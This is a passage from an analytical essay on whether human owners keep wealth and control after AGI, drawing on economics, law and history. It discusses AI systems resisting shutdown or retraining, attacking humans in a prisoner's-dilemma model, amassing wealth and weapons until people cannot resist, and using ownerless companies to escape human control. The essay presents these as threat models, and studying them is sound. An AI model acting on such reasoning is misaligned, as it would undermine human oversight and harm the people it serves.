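The blogger Scott Alexander gave Lermen a different reason why property might survive. Developers train their models to follow a written specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Alexander expects the instructions in these documents to remain roughly what a company would tell a good remote worker, including to serve users well, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board. An executive who wanted to replace those instructions with "obey me" would face objections from the alignment staff, the shareholders and the government. Alexander also thinks AI may go from remote worker to superintelligence too quickly for anyone to adopt a new approach. In that case the new economy would grow out of the old one, and money could still be worth having.

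Alexander defended this only as one possible outcome, and agreed that people would get nothing if the AI was misaligned. Other readers of Lermen's essay doubted that the training works well enough, because models trained on such documents still cheat at programming tasks. Lermen argued that the Model Spec was written for chatbots and would not control a superintelligence. These objections concern alignment, which Alexander's reply depends on, while Assadi's argument relies on the machines' own interest.

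In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026), the legal scholar Jack Boeglin proposes something similar for the law in general, a "law-first approach" to aligning AI with human values. Machines aligned this way would be safer for owners than machines that followed no rules. But legislatures can change the law, and a perfectly law-abiding machine would help carry out an expropriation that a legislature had approved.

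Whoever writes the rules therefore has power over everyone who relies on them. Alexander observed earlier, in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, that a company will always want its AI to follow the company, while a government will want to be followed instead. He wondered whether anyone in government was checking the specifications for what an AI should do if the two conflicted. At the time, a polite letter from the White House might have been enough to change them.

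Alexander and his critics disagreed about how easily one person could take control of the rules. A chief executive would have to replace the alignment staff with loyal and highly competent people, then retrain every important model over several months without anyone telling the government. Alexander pointed out that several of OpenAI's earlier alignment researchers had left, criticised its chief executive and founded competitors. One critic replied that a company could do just as much damage if its leaders and staff agreed to train the AI to favour the company over everyone else, and that nobody inside would then have an obvious reason to stop it.

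Even if no one seized power illegally, the shareholders could lose their influence. Alexander referred Lermen to *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write. In one of its endings, a committee of government officials and company executives controls superintelligent AI. A reader objected that the committee had replaced the shareholders as the ruling class, much as barbarian lords replaced Roman patricians. Alexander replied that wealth still exists in that ending and people with the right investments become billionaires and trillionaires. But the same passage ranks even the richest of them below the few people who control the AI, so their property is safe only as long as the committee chooses to protect it.

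## Machines that hold property of their own

Assadi expects machines to respect human property because they would fear for their own, but machines own nothing today. Letting them own things could give them a reason to keep the rules that protect human owners. It would also give them money they could use to evade or change those rules.

### How a Roman slave could run a business

Under Roman law, a slave was property and could own nothing, but many masters let a slave manage a fund, the *peculium*, which could include cash, tools, a ship or even other slaves. The slave used the fund to buy and sell, and borrowed against it. It still legally belonged to the master, who could take it back at any time, but many masters left it alone, and some slaves saved enough to buy their freedom.

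A merchant who dealt with the slave could sue the master, but normally only up to the value of the fund. If the slave owed a wool merchant 1,500 coins and the fund was worth 1,000, the merchant could recover at most 1,000. If the slave also owed the master 300, the master could deduct that first, which left 700. This limit had exceptions. A master who had ordered the purchase, or had appointed the slave to manage the business that incurred the debt, owed the full amount. A master who had used the wool had to pay for the benefit. If a slave stole or damaged something without the master's knowledge, the master could either pay for it or hand over the slave.

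The *peculium* gave slaves a reason to trade carefully and let masters delegate without risking everything they owned. In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) reports that the legal scholars Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo have found analogies in it for AI. Chesterman also warns that equating AI with oppressed people risks trivialising the achievement of human rights and ignores the difference between feeling something and simulating it. Still, a machine's stake could share a practical weakness of the slave's fund, which lasted only as long as the master allowed.

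### Why owning AGI might start a fight

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that treating AGI as property makes violent conflict more likely. An owner wants everything a machine can produce. If the machine's goals overlap with the owner's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the owner will want to switch off or retrain the first machine, and the police will back the owner. A machine that can plan will expect this and have a reason to resist. The owner also has too little reason to be cautious, because it gets the benefit of the replacement while everyone bears the risk of retaliation.

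They analyse this as a game between humans and AI systems of "moderate" power, meaning systems that people can't reliably control but that would still risk a lot by fighting. Humans can attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely, and the AI can attack by permanently preventing people from pursuing their goals. Each cell of the table lists the AI's payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
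|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. So it does better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true of humans. Both attack and get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if both had ignored each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

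Only the order of the figures matters, and that order assumes that a surprise attack leaves the attacker better off than peace would. If an attacker got only 2,500 from a peaceful opponent, neither side would want to attack unless it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

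Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help in this game, since it already expects to lose everything.

### Why a right not to be switched off fails

An obvious remedy is to give AI systems a right not to be switched off, deleted or retrained without their consent. Their owners could still make them work constantly, or keep an old system running on very few chips while a better aligned one got the rest. Salib and Goldstein suppose that this right would raise an obedient AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lower the payoff of the humans who exploit it from 5,000 to 3,500. In their model this prevents war, because neither side gains by changing course. The AI would get only 1,000 by attacking, and humans would get only 3,000 by ignoring it.

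But this peace depends heavily on the payoffs. The right only moves existing value from humans to the AI. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to ignoring it, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no version of the right could solve it.

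The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because the more generous the promise is, the more humans lose by keeping it. If the AI is getting stronger, humans may want to break the promise while they still can. Leaving the AI alone instead of exploiting it could even make matters worse, because the AI could then get 5,000 by attacking humans.

### Why contracts might succeed

Trade differs from such a right because both sides can gain. Suppose a buyer values a seller's goods at 6 and they agree on a price of 3. Each ends up with 3 if the sale goes through and 1 if it doesn't. If nobody enforces the agreement, the buyer does best by taking the goods without paying, and the seller does best by taking the money without delivering. Each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade. A court that penalises cheating removes the incentive to do it.

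Humans and AI systems couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there would be no court to enforce it. But they could make small bargains that courts can enforce, such as a new vaccine in return for time on someone's computers. In the model, every bargain gives each side a payoff of 3, and an attack ends the trading for good. After 1,667 bargains, each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a surprise attack.

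For this to work, AI systems would need the right to own property. Otherwise their owners could confiscate whatever they earned. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the assets of the merchants it arrested. Foreigners who had lent those merchants money couldn't get it back, so they became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchants. AI systems would also need the right to bring tort claims against people who harmed them. Otherwise someone could threaten to destroy an AI unless it accepted a bad bargain.

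The calculation leaves out discounting, or giving less weight to later gains. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more bargains were needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. Suppose trade brings each side 300 a year and an attack is worth 5,000. A side that discounts the future by 5% a year values endless trade at about 6,000, so it keeps the peace. At 10%, endless trade is worth about 3,000, and no number of bargains makes up for forgoing the attack. A 10% yearly chance that trade will collapse would have roughly the same effect as a 10% discount.

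In the model, an attacker also ends with a total of 5,000 even after a thousand profitable bargains, as if the attack wiped out everything earned before it. An attacker who could keep those earnings would compare the attack only with the bargains still to come. Past trade would then protect no one, and peace would last only while both sides expected much more trade.

Even with Salib and Goldstein's own figures, these rights make peace possible but do not guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack still does best to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while people could still force AI systems to work without pay, because giving up that advantage would convincingly show that people meant to cooperate.

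The evidence cited for the claim that trade promotes peace comes from human societies. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. This is fairly good evidence about groups that will keep having things to sell each other, but it is less clear that people and AIs would.

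### What people would still have to sell

At first people would have plenty to sell, because they own the chips, land and power stations. Salib and Goldstein point out that trade in existing resources lasts only until the AI systems have bought what they want. If people leased these things out instead, the AI systems would have much less reason to keep the peace than if they needed human labour, because they could stop paying rent without losing anything that people produce. People who live on income from their property, as the argument from ownership imagines, would mostly be in the same position as these landlords.

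The long-term case for peace therefore depends on human labour. People may stay better than machines at a few tasks for some time. Even when they are worse at everything, they may have a comparative advantage, meaning they give up less by doing a task than a machine would. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice would lose $500 of legal work by doing the return herself, so she hires Betty.

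An AI could be in Alice's position if it were short of something that people don't use. They imagine one that wants only to discover prime numbers and never has enough chips. It could maintain its own servers better than people can, but that would take computing time away from finding primes. People can do the maintenance without using its chips, so it gains by hiring them. If it were short of energy instead, people would be competing with it for energy, and its best course would be to seize the world's power supply and let them starve.

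Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either. Alice will pay Betty at most $500, because doing the return herself would cost her that much. If an AI could do an hour's maintenance with $2 worth of computing, it would pay a person at most $2 for the same work. Salib and Goldstein think wages could be high because computing time would be so valuable to the AI. That would require chips to remain scarce, but an AI short of chips would have every reason to make more.

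### A stake in the legal system

Dwarkesh Patel makes a broader case for giving AI systems a stake. People's shares and welfare payments will be worth something only if today's system of laws, contracts and property survives, and Patel thinks it is most likely to survive if AI systems benefit from staying in it. He compares them to American workers with six-figure salaries, who give up roughly a fifth of their income to support the old because they would lose more by leaving the system, not out of affection for pensioners. They might leave if the tax were 99% or if the law forbade them to work.

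Patel also argues that people will start with a lot of bargaining power. AI-run firms could in theory build their own civilisation in a desert, but they would grow much faster by leasing existing factories, so any that left would fall behind those that stayed. People's bargaining power is probably temporary, since firms that grow quickly can soon build their own factories. The pensioners in Patel's comparison have more lasting protection because they can vote.

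### The A-corp

Giving a stake to an AI system requires knowing which system to give it to. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who lets an AI agent speed up their internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest deny responsibility.

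Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identification connects an AI's actions to the people behind it, so that a court can hold those people responsible. Thick identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that the law can reward or penalise the AI itself. They want both because people often can't foresee or prevent what their AI agents do. Similarly, it would be strange if courts could punish only a supermarket chain for a murder committed by one of its employees.

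The proposed algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a company that people own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would record its owners, which would provide thin identification. The owner would give an AI manager a digital key, and the law would treat anything done with that key as the company's own act. The manager could issue limited keys to other agents. One key might let an agent inspect a network without changing it, and another might let an agent spend up to $100. A bank or shop would check each key against the registry within milliseconds.

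The manager's interest in the company's money would lead to thick identification. A manager that gave full access to an agent with different goals could lose everything, including the money that pays for the manager's own computing, and could not complain to a court that the agent had exceeded its instructions. It would therefore share control only with systems whose goals it trusted. Companies whose managers chose badly would run out of money and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, the surviving A-corps would behave like single agents that respond to fines and damages.

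The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, much as a Roman master usually risked only the *peculium*. The machine's position would also resemble the slave's, since Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner could take out all the money and close the company. They suggest that a sensible owner would instead let a successful manager use some of the company's assets for its own goals, as a kind of salary. But a salary that the owner can cancel is not the secure property that Salib and Goldstein's game requires. An A-corp does much more to help identify who is responsible for a machine than to give the machine a reason to keep the peace.

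It also doesn't give the owner much more control over daily business than the shareholders described by Berle and Means had. If the manager refused to return the money, the owner could ask the registry to cancel the manager's key, and banks would stop honouring its payments. This is a useful off switch as long as banks and computing suppliers check the registry. Arbel and colleagues propose eventually making these checks compulsory, because some businesses would prefer not to know whom they were dealing with.

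Chesterman worries that legal personality for machines would protect the companies that make them. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing. This would be harder if the car had registered owners, and courts can already make a company's owners pay if they deliberately left it without enough money. Chesterman is willing to consider company structures for AI if any limit on liability is transparent, but thinks that for now no country should make AI systems legal persons in their own right.

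### When the machines become richer than the people

A machine that earns money can use it to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein describe how their proposal to give AIs rights could backfire in this way. In their scenario, a moderately powerful AI receives rights, trades peacefully, and spends its profits on research and weapons until it no longer needs or fears people. It then attacks, and people who might have won an earlier war have no chance.

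To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they would have to tell regulators how they used their computing power. Since a violation might do no immediate harm, the penalty would depend on how far it helped the AI towards becoming uncontrollable. AI systems would also have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. As a last resort, people could prepare a way to cripple the production of advanced chips, which would hurt the machines more than it hurt people.

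These duties are enforceable only while people are strong enough to collect the penalties. Even without a war, people's bargaining position can get worse. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, it can expect 72% from a war, while humans can expect 8%. Peace is still better for both, but the AI will insist on at least 72%, and humans may have to accept anything above 8%. The rights would have prevented a war without keeping humans in control. The human share could also shrink without any threat, if the machines' wealth grew faster.

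Rich machines might also change the law. Salib and Goldstein don't take a firm position on whether AI systems should vote. They observe that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship can make contracts and own property but have few political rights, and that governments seldom tax them into ruin because everyone would lose the benefits of trade. Their proposed ban on buying political influence could be hard to maintain in the United States. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not ban independent spending by companies to influence elections. An A-corp with American owners could readily argue that the ruling protects it too.

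Arbel and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that the profits from automation have to go to someone, and might otherwise go to a few AI companies. They say governments could tax A-corps and share the money, keep AI out of critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only after it had proved trustworthy. They expect people to keep the power to vote for these measures. This is a good answer to the worry about inequality, but it doesn't address the worry that people will lose political control, because it assumes they will keep it.

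### States that refuse machines any property

The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, by contrast, passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny AI legal personhood. Legislators elsewhere, including in Tennessee, have introduced similar bills, and published accounts differ on which have passed.

As introduced by Representative Claggett in the 2025–2026 session, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and prevent them from becoming legal persons, marrying, or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Under its property clause, no AI system could be a legal entity capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property", including land, bank accounts and digital assets. The clause would assign everything an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

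The second part would ensure that somebody owned the earnings, but it would not always settle who that was. One company may develop a model, another deploy it as a shopping agent, and a third operate it in a data centre. If the agent made $1,000 that no contract covered, all three could claim the money under the clause.

A statute also cannot by itself stop a machine from controlling property. A legislature can refuse to recognise a trading program's control over a bank account, but a program that has the password and moves the money controls the account in fact. Under the bill, the program's owner would have to supervise it properly and would usually be responsible for the harm it caused. These duties give owners reasons to keep control, which may be the most that a law of this kind can do.

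If Salib and Goldstein are right, laws that bar AI systems from owning property keep people and AI systems in a situation where each side does best by attacking the other. But their argument applies only to AI systems that are misaligned and strong enough to threaten people. Denying property to weaker systems adds little danger and prevents them from building up wealth. The disagreement is therefore largely about when to let AI systems own property, and it may be hard to tell when a system is about to become dangerous.

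### A company with no people in it

A machine might get the benefits of ownership without becoming a legal person. The law professor Shawn Bayern, whose work Arbel and colleagues cite, has argued that ordinary company law already lets software control a legal entity. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called "members".

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
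2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, that commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The person transfers the program and some money to the company.
4. The person resigns, and no one takes their place.

If the company survives the last step, it can own property and make contracts, and no human owns it or has the right to overrule the program. It may not survive, because many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a certain period, often 90 days. Bayern argues that under some statutes the operating agreement can override this rule. Another version uses two companies, each the only member of the other, so that neither is ever without a member. Courts might reject either arrangement.

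Wyoming and Tennessee have gone some way towards allowing software to run companies by recognising decentralised autonomous organisations, which can make decisions through an algorithm. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki would ban algorithms from running businesses because he thinks such businesses would mostly be useful for crime.

Ohio's bill might not stop Bayern's company. A court could decide that the program was acting as a manager, which the bill forbids, but the founder could set up the company in a state with no such rule, and American states generally recognise one another's companies. The bill's property clause might not help either, because it gives an AI system's earnings to the person responsible for deploying it, and an LLC counts as a person under the Ohio General Assembly's definitions. If the company had deployed the program, the earnings would go to the company, and the program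 would control how the company spent them.

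## Whether the owners' share of wealth lasts

The fifth premise of the argument from ownership is that the human owners' share of the world's wealth does not shrink to nothing. This premise can fail without theft, war or any change in the law, because a company with no human owner, such as Bayern's, keeps whatever it earns. People could ignore a few such companies if they stayed small. Some writers expect today's owners and their heirs to keep nearly all the world's wealth, while others expect machines to acquire most of it through ordinary business.

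### Why extra capital used to earn less

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers. If owners kept accumulating hammers, for example, there would be too few workers to use them all, so each extra hammer would earn less and wages would rise.

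They compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs another oasis earns more, mostly at the expense of the other owners. But if all the owners keep digging until the desert becomes a swamp, the price of water falls so far that they earn less in total than when they started.

How far this happens with capital depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity, σ (sigma), is about 2. Under the standard formula, if capital per worker grows *k* times and technology stays the same, the ratio of capital income to wages changes by a factor of *k*^((σ − 1)/σ). The table applies this formula to an economy where capital starts with a third of all income.

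| Capital per worker | Capital's share of income if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 33% | 33% |
| Doubles | 20% | 41% |
| Grows tenfold | 5% | 61% |
| Grows a thousandfold | 0.05% | 94% |

Most estimates put σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Capital's share of income has nevertheless stayed between about 20% and 40% in rich countries, because inventors kept finding ways for each worker to use more capital. Robots that could do every job, including building and repairing robots, would stay useful however many there were. Trammell and Patel expect the share of income going to the owners of such robots to rise towards 100%.

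The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that the share could rise a long way, but doubts that it would reach 100%. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that people will keep adding capital only while it returns perhaps 3–5% a year after depreciation. Rapid progress makes that return harder to earn, because last year's machines become obsolete. If a chip costs $100, earns $35 in a year and loses $30 of its value, the owner makes 5%. If more chips come into use and each earns only $32, the owner makes 2% and has little reason to buy another.

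Wages might also survive because some work remains too complex for machines. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which machines gradually take over more complex tasks. Wages may rise forever if there is always enough work too complex for machines, but they collapse if machines eventually master everything people can do. In that case, people would depend on what they owned or on what others chose to give them.

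### Why early owners might stay ahead

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, 2024) argues that people who are rich when AI takes over the work will keep their advantage permanently. At present, talented people often outdo rivals with more money. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he started the rocket company Blue Origin. SpaceX started two years later and had less money for most of its history, but far outdid Blue Origin. Talented people are rare and hard for investors to recognise, and many care more about their own projects than about a salary.

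AI would remove all three obstacles. Once an excellent AI researcher existed, anyone who could pay for the chips could run a copy, and the copy would probably not insist on its own projects. An investor could start hundreds of companies without looking for human founders. Newcomers without money would have nothing to offer that the rich could not buy.

Scott Alexander restated the argument in Astral Codex Ten. If everyone has access to about equally good AI investment advice, everyone earns the same return, so all fortunes grow at the same rate and each owner's share of total wealth stays the same.

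Trammell and Patel expect shares of wealth to change, but only among the owners and their heirs. They expect most wealth to end up with those who start out richest, save the most, take roughly the risks that maximise long-run growth, and can commit themselves and their heirs to doing the same. Today new fortunes go partly to founders and early employees, which keeps those who are already rich from ending up with everything. They think this will end "when the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down".

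The essay never defends the assumption in that phrase that an AI able to found and run a company will keep none of the proceeds. Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* lists several more assumptions: that humans remain the main holders of capital, that they continue to make sensible investment decisions although machines are much cleverer, and that a working government can collect its taxes. Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows if all of these hold, but thinks it implausible that they all will.

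Trammell and Patel's description of the successful heir also fits a machine better than a person. A person has to spend money on food and housing, and may lose patience or have extravagant children. An AI system could reinvest everything and stick to the same plan for centuries. An AI system that was legally allowed to own shares would start out much poorer than the richest families, but could eventually overtake any that spent more of their income.

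Wealth can also grow without a human owner under existing law. Nobody owns an American foundation's money, even if people sit on its board. These foundations generally have to pay out 5% of their assets each year, so one that earned 5% would stay about the same size. If automation raised its return to 50%, it could pay out 5% and still grow by more than 40% a year. Trammell and Patel expect foundations that spend slowly to receive a growing share of income.

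### How owners could lose without being robbed

Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) gives five reasons to expect human owners to lose their share of wealth. It assumes that people own all the capital at the start and that peace, markets and the rule of law continue.

Today's owners may not keep their share of wealth, partly because the most valuable kind of capital changes. Farmland was the main form of wealth before the Industrial Revolution, and factories and railways later earned far more. Someone who owns a lot of today's capital may own little of the kind that becomes most valuable next. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, according to Trammell and Patel. A cheap house in Kansas City does nothing to help build or power robots, so its owner may gain little from automation.

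Millidge's next reason is that owners who can't predict which capital will matter would find it very difficult to buy some of everything. An index fund holds shares in companies that are already large and listed, whereas much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new firms. Those firms may need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares. The problem may be getting worse, since the private share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, by Trammell and Patel's figures. They think this gives rich investors an advantage over poor ones. But if AI systems founded the new firms and could own them, rich human investors might be left out too.

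Millidge also expects owners to lose some of the value their capital produces to the machines that use it, because the owners won't know how much to charge. Suppose a person leases identical computers to two independent AI firms, one of which could make $100 from its computer and the other $60. If the owner knew this, they would charge the firms $100 and $60 and take all $160. But an owner who didn't know, and had to set one price, would do best to charge both $60. The first firm would then keep $40, a quarter of the total, and could invest it. Medieval landlords lost less in this way because they knew roughly what a field would yield.

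Complicated rules could have a similar effect. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a post on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical case in which some French nobles make the kingdom's law and finances so complex that the others legally lose their wealth. Owners who couldn't follow the paperwork of an economy run by machines could lose theirs the same way.

Another of the five reasons is managers' advantage over shareholders. Millidge thinks people may lose practical control because of it well before their share of the wealth falls very far. The last reason is growth, which repeats any loss from the owners' share many times and adds new capital that the original owners don't hold.

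The leak depends on the AI firms being independent, because if people owned the firm that kept the $40, the money would still go to people. Owners would also lose much less if they used their own AI systems to estimate what each customer would pay, provided those systems were well aligned and as capable as the customers'. Millidge's argument is therefore strongest if machines can own property, or if the machines that work for people quietly keep something for themselves.

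### How much a small leak matters

Millidge writes that keeping ownership of a growing economy is "essentially mathematically impossible" unless the existing owners capture 100% of the new value. Millidge argues that if they lose even 1% to newcomers in each round of growth, their share shrinks by 1% each time and eventually disappears.

A simple model, which is not Millidge's own, shows how long this would take. In each round all capital earns a return *r*, and everyone reinvests everything. Machines keep the full return on what they own, while people lose a fraction *L* of their return to the machines. Each round then multiplies the people's share by

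(1 + (1 − *L*)*r*) / (1 + *r*)

If capital doubles each round, *r* is 1. With *L* at 1%, people's share falls by only half a percent per round, because the leak affects only the new wealth. Their share halves in about 138 rounds. Millidge takes 1% of the whole share each round, which halves it in 69 rounds. The two counts nearly agree if each round's new wealth is much larger than all the wealth before it.

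No economy is likely to double 138 times. If energy use doubled along with wealth, humanity would need the sun's entire output after about 44 doublings. With a 1% leak, people would still own about 80% of everything by then. So Millidge is wrong that owners must capture all the value, unless growth can continue far beyond 44 doublings.

A large leak is very different, and Millidge guesses that existing owners today capture less than half of new value.

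| Leak (*L*) | Doublings until people's share halves | Share after 20 doublings | Share after 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 90% | 80% |
| 10% | 14 | 36% | 10% |
| 25% | 5 | 7% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 0.3% | 0.0003% |

After 20 doublings the economy is about a million times larger, so people with 0.3% of it are still more than 3,000 times richer than when they began. In the earlier example for the fifth premise, people's wealth grew by 5% a year and the total by 10%, which corresponds to an *r* of 10% and an *L* of 50%.

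Nobody knows what *L* would be. Millidge gives no source for the guess about today's owners, and the newcomers who take the rest today are other people. Trammell and Patel would expect the newcomers' share to fall sharply once founders were machines that somebody owned. *L* might be close to zero if the machines were also aligned, or as high as Millidge suggests if millions of independent AI firms could own property.

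People's share of wealth can also shrink without any leak, because they spend part of their income. If people spend a tenth of their returns and machines reinvest everything, people's wealth grows more slowly than the machines' wealth. This would hardly matter while machines owned almost nothing. But if machines started with 1% of all capital, and fully reinvested capital doubled each round, they would own as much as people after about 90 rounds, or about 16 if people spent half their returns.

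### Taxing the machines

A government could offset the leak by taxing what machines earn. Suppose it takes a fraction *T* of the returns on machine-owned capital and gives the money to people, who invest it. The people's share then settles where the amount leaking out equals the amount coming back, at

*T* / (*L* + *T*)

With a 1% leak, a 1% tax keeps half of all capital in human hands, and a 9% tax keeps 90%. With a 50% leak, a 10% tax keeps only a sixth, and people need a 50% tax to keep half. Wages or rent that machines paid to people would help in the same way as a tax.

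The formula doesn't include what people owned at the start. If the leak and the tax stayed the same, people who began with everything would eventually have the same share as people who began with almost nothing. Their long-run share would depend on the power to tax.

Trammell and Patel favour a heavy tax on capital but acknowledge that it would be hard to collect. Owners can move capital abroad by building new factories there and letting the old ones wear out. If capital returns 5% a year, the low-tax country could have twice as much capital as the high-tax one in around a decade. If it returns 100%, this could happen in a year. Owners could also put automated factories in places with no workers, including the open ocean and space.

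Governments can sometimes force tax havens to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. But Switzerland's small population limited the size of its economy. A haven full of robots could grow larger than all the countries pressuring it.

Other taxes are easier to collect but less useful here. Land can't move, but land and other natural resources now earn only about 5% of the world's income. If a tax on them brought in 5% of the machines' returns, it would preserve 83% of people's share with a 1% leak, but only 9% with a 50% leak. A tax on consumption would fall mainly on people. Mowshowitz points out that AI systems don't consume in the usual sense, so such a tax would only speed up the loss of control.

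People would also have to keep enough power over the government to make it collect the tax. Trammell and Patel argue that people don't have to be useful to have power, because the ability to do serious damage, for example with engineered viruses, can also force a government to listen. Kulveit replied in a comment that viruses threaten people much more than a state that runs on machines, and that such a state would have a reason to keep fewer people around.

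Kulveit seems right that this is a poor foundation for democracy. A better hope is to set up the tax early, while machines own little and people still run the police, the courts and the army. Millidge expects human political power on Earth to outlast human economic power, which would leave some time for this. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways of sharing the proceeds, such as wealth funds and grants of capital, but sets aside how a state would raise the money.

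### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Millidge's main historical evidence is the fate of Europe's landowners. Before the Industrial Revolution they held most of the capital and controlled the government, much as people would at the start of an AI economy. Industry needed heavy investment, and the landowners had the money. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor or irrelevant force, peacefully in some countries.

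British records allow a partial test. Matthew Bond and Julien Morton studied the wealth that hereditary peers left at death between 1858 and 2018. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* reports that the average, in today's money, was over £20 million in the first decades of the twentieth century, fell to about £5 million after the Second World War, and recovered to nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. Even at the low point, the average peer was among the richest 1% of people in Britain.

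The fall in British peers' wealth came too late for industrialisation alone to explain it. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, date its beginning to after the First World War, when Britain had been industrial for about a century. They also found no link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland. This suggests that many peers had moved money out of land before it lost value, though probate records don't list what each peer owned. If so, the peers largely solved two of Millidge's problems, the change in the form of capital and the difficulty of investing in new industries.

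The peerage kept up its average wealth partly by admitting rich newcomers. From the 1880s, governments gave more peerages to businessmen, who were much richer than the old landed families. Bond and Morton's earlier article, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), found that the wealth of these new peers hid a decline among the others between the wars. Humanity could keep up its average wealth in this way only by counting machines as human.

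The averages are also a poor measure of the peers' share of the whole economy. Because Britain's population nearly tripled between 1858 and 2018, a family whose wealth stayed at the same multiple of the average income would have ended with little more than a third of its original share of the total. Millidge's claim is about shares, so it could hold even for a family that stayed very rich.

Peers lost political control before they lost most of their money. Landed gentry and aristocrats still made up 44% of the House of Commons in 1865, according to *British Parliamentary Reform in the 19th Century*, an entry in the user-written encyclopedia h2g2. Two years later, Parliament extended the vote to many urban workers, and the electorate grew by 97%, according to Berlinski and Dewan. Parliament extended the vote again in 1884. The hereditary House of Lords could still veto any bill until 1911,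 according to Revision World's *Politics and parties 1868–1918*, even though more than 60% of men could by then vote for the Commons.

Heavy taxation came soon afterwards. The top rate of inheritance tax rose from 8% in 1894 to 20% in 1910, 40% in 1920 and 80% by 1950. Peers who inherited their titles after the 1920 increase left much less when they died. Some of them probably hid wealth in trusts, and the economic historian Neil Cummins estimates that hidden wealth accounts for 20–32% of the apparent decline among the richest Britons up to 1992. The loss of the veto wasn't the only cause of the higher taxes, because the cost of the First World War also pushed them up. But a House of Lords that could still block any tax bill would have been well placed to resist.

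This history supports Millidge's conclusion better than the explanation for it. Other wealthy Britons lost ground at about the same time as the peers, and the richest 1%'s share of the country's wealth fell from about 70% to less than 20%. Taxes and wider political changes probably reduced the peers' fortunes more than leakage to clever industrialists did. In the tax formula, the peers were the ones paying, because other people had gained the power to set *T*.

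Many heirs of Britain's old families are still rich, which is one objection to the comparison. Their ancestors' property did protect their standard of living, but the heirs did not inherit the power to choose many of the members of Parliament and veto its laws. Owners in some other countries fared worse. Russia's nobles owned vast estates when the Bolsheviks took power in 1917, and lost them by decree within months.

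## Institutions that could enforce continued control

The Russian state protected the nobles' titles for centuries, then abolished them as soon as other people took control of it. Owners of machines would also depend on institutions, but they would need protection from the machines as well as from people. A court, a regulator, a treaty body or a group of shareholders could provide that protection only if it met five tests.

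- **Identify:** it can tell which machine did something and who owns that machine.
- **Detect:** it finds out when a machine or its owner breaks a rule.
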